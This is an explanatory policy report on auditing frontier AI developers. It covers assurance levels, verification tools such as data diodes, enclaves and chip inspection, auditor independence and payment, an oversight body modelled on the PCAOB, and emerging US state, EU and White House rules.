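A *data diode* is a link that carries information in only one direction. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such a link could carry continuous reports that, for instance, a data center is still running the audited model and hasn't started training another. An attacker couldn't use the link to send commands into the data center.

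The link should also be slow. At 1,000 bits a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. But sending a short description of a new training method, which could be very valuable to a competitor, would take a few seconds, so the parties still have to agree on what the link may carry.

### When the evidence is also the secret

The hardest part of that negotiation is the *transparency-security trade-off*, which Brundage and colleagues take from the study of arms control. The information that would convince outsiders that a party is keeping its promises is often what the party most needs to protect, or is mixed in with it.

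When accounting for its compute, for example, a company may have to show that a six-week job was an ordinary training run by revealing the model's size, how it divided the work among the chips and which new method made the run efficient. The auditor wants only the total compute, but has no reason to believe that figure without the details.

Brundage and colleagues describe some solutions that need no new technology. Companies could do background checks on auditors before showing them the most sensitive files. They could also set up *clean rooms*, the isolated physical or digital spaces that businesses use to study confidential information before a merger. The people allowed in, the *clean team*, take no part in decisions where the information would give them a conflict of interest.

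These measures could start immediately, and an experienced auditor in a clean room can follow an unexpected lead, which a zero-knowledge proof can't do. But auditors who see trade secrets will still know them after leaving the room. The company also needs to vet every new auditor, and few people are qualified.

Another way to limit leaks is to divide the information among several auditors. One might see how many chips the company has, a second might see the training records, and a third might examine the models, so that no single auditor could leak everything. However, they might then miss a hidden training run, since it may show up only when somebody compares the chip count with the training records. The auditors should therefore share totals even if they can't share details.

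Rewards for whistleblowers work best when many people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If three people know, it is about 14%. A reward could therefore do a lot to deter a large secret training run but little to deter an engineer who quietly disables a filter. The assumption of independence makes these chances look too high, because a company would choose its most loyal staff for a secret project. If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people will need to know, and the reward will lose much of its effect.

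The technical solutions have the opposite strengths. A proof or an enclave reveals only what the parties agreed to reveal, even if the auditor wants to see more, and can repeat the same check thousands of times. But somebody has to specify the check in advance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could help by summarizing or paraphrasing confidential documents without their sensitive details. For example, the auditor could read a version of an incident report that includes the error, the dates and the response but omits the training method the team was testing.

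*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an early version. A language model works on private text inside an enclave, while a model from a different vendor monitors it and paraphrases text. One test used 250 documents, far fewer than a large company holds. A summary can also leave out a crucial sentence. The agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were often wrong or overconfident, and an auditor who sees only the summary can't check it for such errors.

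An AAL-3 audit will probably need both technical tools for routine checks and a few trusted people for unexpected issues. An AAL-4 audit can't rely as heavily on trusted people, because its users may not agree on whom to trust.

### What "treaty-grade" adds

Brundage and colleagues connect AAL-4 with agreements between the United States and China because each government would have to assume that the other might help its own companies cheat. A company has a limited budget for deceiving an auditor, while a government can also order a chip maker to cooperate, threaten employees who might talk, and assign intelligence officers to help with the deception.

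Several of the assumptions in the table then fail. If a Chinese data center uses American chips, for example, a Chinese official may suspect that the chips secretly report to the United States. An American inspector may suspect that Chinese engineers have opened the chips and extracted the secret numbers used to sign the fingerprints. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore judges that signatures from trusted chips are probably not enough on their own against a government that controls the data center.

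It recommends adding evidence from outside the chips. *Analog sensors* can measure how much power a data center draws, which may show roughly what kind of work it is doing. This helps with the trade-off because such coarse readings reveal few trade secrets. Another proposal at the workshop, from Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND, uses the chips' memory. If an inspector can confirm that a chip's memory is full of data the inspector chose, the memory has no room for a hidden model. This may avoid the need to replace hardware in existing data centers.

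AAL-4 auditors would also take chips apart to look for tampering. If 1% of the chips were altered, auditors would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, more than the "several million dollars" that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a year of AAL-4. If only one chip in a thousand were altered, auditors would have to destroy about 3,000 for the same chance.

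A treaty might not need all of AAL-4, though. If the two governments agreed only to limit the size of training runs, they would not need to know whether each company's staff followed the release check. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be far easier to verify than a ban on fine-tuning for cyberattacks. Treaty-grade evidence for one narrow promise could therefore be available well before anyone can offer AAL-4 for a whole company.

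Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other can make such agreements. They aren't sure slowing AI down would be worthwhile, but they want governments to have the option.

The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. Brundage and colleagues expect that AAL-4 would need government involvement, staff with security clearances and perhaps auditors from several countries. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic did not let the UK AI Security Institute test one of its models before release, although comparable American organizations could. TNW had not confirmed the story, and Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. If the report is true, even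 a friendly government's institute that had tested Anthropic's models before could not count on access to the next one, and a Chinese inspector would presumably have less chance.

### Whether the 2027 dates still look realistic

The dates that Brundage and colleagues gave, early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, depended on significant investment beginning soon.

The publicly known funding is small. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years for work on enclaves. The entry has no date, so the grant may be older than the proposal. Together these come to $18.4 million. If an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, auditing four companies for one year would leave nothing for research. Companies and governments may be spending more in private.

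Other support is at an earlier stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists quick research grants, a program for people who want to found organizations, and three groups that were hiring engineers to build prototypes. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data. Anthropic has promised a prototype of *provable inference*, which would link each answer to the exact weights that produced it.

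By December 2026, no one had publicly reported a pilot of AAL-3 as a whole. METR's embedded team is perhaps the closest, but it can't see the models' architecture, and no one has announced that the team is doing compute accounting. Brundage and colleagues recommend beginning with low-tech pilots that rely on heavily vetted people, and a company could start one in early 2027. An AAL-3 audit that could rule out large hidden training runs looks unlikely that early. Since AAL-3 involves several years of work, the first full audit would not finish until about the end of the decade.

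Late 2027 looks much too early for AAL-4. The public demonstrations consist of an enclave test of one small model, proofs for modest-sized models and a commercial service that protects users' data. Nobody has yet combined the tools at a frontier company and paid skilled attackers to defeat them. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of the methods were not ready for use at scale, although the participants were optimistic that recent advances were bringing them within reach.

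Better hardware can't settle every doubt. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" outside the test settings. He was speaking about evaluations in general, but the difficulty would remain at AAL-4 even if nobody could interfere with the test.

The promise that AAL-4 auditors would notice any breach of a key assumption before it did significant harm seems the least likely to be kept. Bounds on computing power can tighten steadily as the tools improve. But a thief needs only a few minutes to copy a model's weights, and by the time the auditor notices, the thief can be running the model on chips that no auditor has inspected.

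## Auditors, payment, oversight and the law

Better hardware can make an auditor's evidence harder to fake, but readers still have to trust the people who interpret it. Brundage and colleagues therefore specify who should do the audit at each AAL and what the work involves. In January 2026, most of the institutions the upper levels depend on did not exist.

### Who may audit

| Level | Who audits | Independence rules |
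|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One evaluation organization or a small team | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2 | One or more accredited organizations, with a lead auditor and perhaps specialist subcontractors | Cooling-off periods; income from several clients; disclosed terms of engagement |
| AAL-3 | Several accredited auditors for several years; an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit | Stricter financial disclosure; payment from someone other than the company |
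| AAL-4 | Accredited lead auditors and a range of subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Possibly security clearances and auditors from several countries |

A *cooling-off period* is a minimum gap between working for a company and auditing it, or the other way round.

The paper says AAL-2 auditors should have accreditation, but it also recommends founding the program that would accredit them. On a strict reading, METR's team inside Anthropic can't complete an AAL-2 audit until somebody accredits METR, however much the team sees. That seems too strict for an evaluator with METR's public record, but a buyer who has never heard of an auditor has little besides accreditation to judge it by.

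The program would certify basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to train academics, including graduate students, because specialists are scarce. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess the safety of frontier AI full-time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. If an AAL-3 audit occupies eleven people, auditing the 12 companies that had safety frameworks by May 2025 would take about 130 people, a large part of the field.

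Few organizations have all the necessary skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine governance and internal controls, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the question, but her point is sound. Brundage and colleagues propose that specialists work under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. A company's internal audit department wouldn't count as independent, even if it doesn't report to the product teams.

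### How payment and access can bias an audit

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing $52 million if it upset Enron, and it could end up auditing work it had helped design. Its internal incentives also favored keeping clients satisfied. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company, as cases where auditors depended heavily on a few large clients and were under pressure to keep them.

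An auditor who approves false accounts also risks its reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* uses Andersen's collapse to illustrate that one case of fraud can destroy an auditor. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. An auditor collects fees every year, while a scandal may never come, or may come after the responsible partner has retired.

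Accountants' rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. At the 10% limit, a firm that charges a client $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit needs total annual fees of at least $10 million, and one that charges $5 million a year for AAL-3 needs at least $50 million. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies and charged them all equally would need at least ten clients. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients.

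Big accounting and consulting firms could easily meet the 10% limit, but they often want to sell other services to the same company. Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic, which is the sort of relationship that rules against combining auditing and consulting are meant to prevent, though it doesn't show that Accenture's evaluation at Anthropic will be biased.

A company can also influence an auditor it doesn't pay. Anthropic did not pay METR for its work, but METR needs Anthropic's consent to study the next unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this gives assessors an implicit reason to avoid findings that might lose them future access. An assessor could protect the relationship without lying, by leaving an awkward question until the last week and then running out of time, and readers would not know it had done so.

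METR's record is some evidence against this worry. METR published an unfavorable review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026 and got much deeper access later that year. But this is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly promised to welcome outside scrutiny. A company that had made no such promise could quietly stop inviting the evaluator.

A company that can choose its auditor can hire several and publish only the most favorable report. Suppose it privately hires three, each with a 60% chance of finding a serious hidden problem. If the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one misses the problem is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A reader who started with a 20% estimate of a hidden problem, and thinks the company hired only one auditor, will lower it to about 9% after the clean report, but the correct figure is about 16%. A public register that recorded every audit before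 it began would show that two reports were missing.

### Other ways to pay

An auditor's payment must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this rule necessary but not enough, because an auditor who gets the same fee either way may still hope for next year's contract. They wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026 but recommended none in particular, since there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

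Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund paid for by frontier AI companies, on the grounds that philanthropic money is unpredictable and insufficient. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. An auditor paid from the fund would depend less on any one company but still depend on the industry, which could cut the budget after a bad year. The fund would therefore need trustees whom the companies can't remove.

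A compulsory levy would avoid this problem, because a company couldn't stop paying after a bad report. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.05% would raise $5 million, about enough for a year of AAL-3. A flat fee of $5 million would be trivial for the largest developers but could ruin a small one, so the charge would need to be set carefully. A levy would probably require a law, and somebody would still have the power to decide which auditors get the money.

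Insurers could pay instead, and they have good reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is most useful for the ordinary risks of running and using AI systems and less useful for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might pay to find out how often an agent deletes customers' files, but it has little reason to pay for a search for a secret training run if its policies don't cover the consequences. Business customers in high-stakes sectors could also pay, though each would prefer that the others pay.

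None of these arrangements prevents a company from shopping for a favorable auditor if the company still picks the auditor. A regulator or the managers of the fund could assign one instead, perhaps by lot from a list of qualified firms. The company might then get an auditor who lacks the right expertise, or who also works for its main competitor. It would therefore need a right to object, but only on stated grounds. Otherwise it could keep objecting until it got the auditor it wanted.

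### Shares, former employees and refusals

Many of the people who know most about frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company being audited, and let others on the team own them if they disclose it. Former employees may find it hard to sell their shares, because many of these companies aren't publicly traded. Indirect holdings are harder to avoid, since an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a small part of several AI companies. The paper leaves such cases for later standards.

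Cooling-off periods also deprive auditors of expertise. A two-year gap would exclude an engineer who left a company's safety team last month and knows which logs to ask for. By the time she could join the audit, much of her knowledge would be out of date. The paper suggests letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, with someone else in charge. But the subcontractor could end up doing all the real work, with the lead auditor in charge only in name. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which this improved financial audits.

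Even an auditor with no ties to the company can't force it to open its files. If the company refuses without justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that the withheld evidence is unfavorable to the company. This goes further than the usual qualified or withheld conclusion, from which a reader learns only that evidence is missing.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden problem when honest companies rarely refuse. Suppose again that the reader sees a 20% chance of a serious hidden problem, and that companies with such a problem refuse a request half the time. If only 10% of companies without one refuse it, a refusal raises the estimate to about 56%. If 40% of them refuse it, perhaps because the request would expose a valuable training method, the estimate rises only to about 24%. An auditor should therefore draw a much stronger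 conclusion from a refusal to produce release records than from a refusal to reveal the model's architecture. Independent arbitration would help, because a company with a poor excuse would have to defend it to someone other than the auditor.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organizations founded in December 2025, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI. All eight are in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation and describe its main conditions:

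- Payment must not depend on the results.
- The evaluator must be independent and must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.
- The evaluator must be free to choose its methods, its measures and what counts as success or failure.
- Readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

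These conditions concern the terms of the work more than its depth, so a year-long investigation could fail them if its contract were secret. An evaluator could also meet them with a three-week API test, and so follow AEF-1 while offering only limited assurance. Following AEF-1 does make a report easier to interpret, because a reader who knows that the company blocked access to internal models won't assume that the evaluator checked them.

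SecureBio says it follows AEF-1 and adds rules of its own. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. SecureBio does withhold hazardous information and protected intellectual property, and it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private so companies can't train their models on them.

But SecureBio works for Anthropic in the lowest tier of embedded evaluators, who need the company's approval to publish. Because Anthropic can block publication, it has little need for a right to redact. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, but in general an evaluator's principles protect readers only if its contract includes them.

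The forum consists of evaluators, so they have written the rules for their own work. AEF-1 and the AAL proposal also share several authors. Professions normally start this way, and the people who had signed restrictive contracts probably knew best what was wrong with those contracts. But somebody else should therefore check whether evaluators follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public analysis of whether assessments meet AEF-1, along with regular reports on audit quality.

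### A body that inspects auditors

The long-term proposal is a body similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal. A private non-profit would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Government approval of the standards would give the body legitimacy. Its private status would let it pay more than a government agency can, which matters because it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

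One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access and see whether the two agree. This works reasonably well for an AAL-2 audit, because the logs and release records still exist. It works less well at AAL-3, because the second auditor can't attend release meetings that have already happened and would have to rely on the first auditor's notes, much as an AAL-2 auditor relies on the company's records. Repeating one audit in ten would add about 10% to the industry's audit costs and expose the secrets of each company re-audited to a second set of outsiders.

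The industry could also capture the body that oversees it. Brundage and colleagues want many of the body's board members to come from outside both AI and auditing. They also want several governments to have the power to appoint and remove board members, and the body's funding to come from several sources. Sharing power among governments reduces the influence of any one of them, but it may slow decisions, and the body would have to revise its standards faster than financial regulators normally do.

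The PCAOB has a mixed record. Its inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for carelessness and for box-ticking that could miss systemic problems. The inspections uncovered these failures, but the failures kept happening. Inspection probably improves audits, but not enough to make them reliable at catching a determined fraud.

Harsher penalties could make some auditors more careful and drive others away. An auditor who charges $500,000 may be sued for losses many times larger, and the audited company itself may sue if an honest report lowers its share price. Auditors therefore have good reason to decline the riskiest clients, which are the ones that most need an audit. A legal *safe harbor*, which protects auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, would reduce this danger. It has to be narrow, or an injured customer might be unable to hold either the developer or the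 auditor liable.

### What laws and agreements require

The rules that existed or were in preparation by late 2026 deal much more with whether to have an audit than with how thorough it should be.

| Rule | Status | What it asks for | Would AAL-1 work be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | An independent audit of frontier developers every year | Probably too narrow in scope; the required depth is unclear |
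| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Working groups on standards for auditors; a state register of auditors | Undefined until the standards exist |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent external evaluations of models, with "appropriate" access | Probably, for many models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside assessment of whether safety controls work | Probably |

Illinois goes furthest. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 315 requires frontier developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance, and to update it and undergo an independent audit every year. The law also has rules on keeping and publishing the audit results. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and commented on the bill's wording, so it is not a neutral source. Its description doesn't mention a minimum length or assurance level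 for the audit.

An AAL-1 audit of one chatbot seems too narrow for a framework that covers the company's governance and cybersecurity. But an auditor could cover everything in the framework and still do little more than read policies and collect signed statements. That audit would be broader than an AAL-1 audit but no deeper, and its conclusions would probably be out of date well before the next annual audit.

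California has started by regulating AI auditors. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for *independent verification organizations*, the law's name for private AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. According to the Transparency Coalition, neither requires developers to commission an audit. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend how to license such auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

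Registration would let California exclude auditors who have done dishonest work. It might also give some evaluators a reason to avoid the word "audit". METR already insists that some of its early work didn't qualify as an audit. Depending on how the law defines an audit, a careless firm might avoid registering by calling its work an "assessment", and customers may not notice the difference.

New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier SB 53 give auditors requirements to check a company against. But Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing laws, which generally require a company only to have some kind of safety and security policy. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass a very thorough audit of its legal compliance.

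The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with some of the duties in the AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs, republished by the Future of Life Institute. Companies that sign it are presumed to comply with those duties. In January 2026, Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed. Signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified assessors. The shortage of auditors is therefore also a legal matter, because a company may be able to cite it to avoid an evaluation.

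The code mainly requires model evaluations, which AAL-1 work can often provide, though "appropriate" access could mean more than an API for a model with unusually dangerous abilities. The code may also help deeper audits through its record-keeping rules. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years and document external evaluations in their reports. An auditor in 2030 could then use those records to investigate what a company knew about a model it released in 2026.

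The White House accord of September 2026 is much looser. It calls for an outside assessment of a company's controls and an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the response. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and a company could probably hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would suit a firm that is already accredited, but they would also prevent the worst abuses.

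Some audit firms are acting before governments do. Desai reports that the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders, have announced a joint product that combines a SOC 2 report with a certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. Quarterly retesting is better than annual retesting, but a certificate for a customer's agent provides little information about the company that trained the agent's underlying model.

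### Private auditors, government auditors and weak audits

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that private firms can pay more, specialize and grow faster than government agencies, and that spreading authority among several organizations makes politically motivated investigations less likely. They also cite polling in which Americans preferred assessment by independent experts to direct testing by the government.

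The claim about growth is open to question. At the time, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which made it much bigger than METR or Apollo. Its American counterpart had far less, so a government can build a large team but may choose not to. Governments can also give auditors classified information about threats, and a law can compel a company to open its files, whereas a private evaluator normally has to ask for access.

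The European Commission may gain unusually strong powers to access models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, welcomed draft rules under which the Commission's access for evaluations would include model weights, the infrastructure hosting them and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The AI Act mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The model access in the draft rules is closer to AAL-3 than to AAL-1. The Commission would still need staff with the skills to use the weights, and it would have to hire them in the same small market.

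Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator has too little expertise. The American regulator gradually delegated so much work to Boeing that the company certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues use the case to argue for independent private auditors, but it is an equally good argument for better-funded regulators, since private auditors can also be understaffed or afraid of the company.

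The choice between public and private auditors depends partly on the assurance level. A government doesn't need to run every three-week API test, but private auditors alone are unlikely to satisfy two rival governments at AAL-4. For the levels between, private auditors with secure funding and a strong inspector seem the most practical arrangement, provided the public body can take over an audit if it finds the auditor has failed.

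Some critics worry that auditing will start before it is good enough. A law can create demand for audits much faster than anyone can train auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that tests that measure what assessors intend remain notoriously hard to design, and that people disagree about the main risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession.

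A weak audit can be worse than none if readers overestimate it. Suppose an audit has only a 5% chance of finding a serious hidden problem, but an insurer thinks the chance is 60%. After a clean report, the insurer lowers its estimate of the risk from 20% to about 9%, when it should lower it only to about 19%. If the insurer refuses any company above 10%, it will now cover this one, which it would have refused without an audit. A law that rewards audits could increase the harm from this mistake. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

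Industry prefers to let developers decide whether they need an audit. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate". This discretion would spare scarce auditors from spending months on a harmless model, but it would also let the companies with the most to hide avoid an audit. A law requiring audits of the most capable developers, with a stated minimum of access, time and coverage, would address both problems better. If there aren't enough auditors, the law could start with the few companies closest to the state of the art and extend to others as more auditors qualify.
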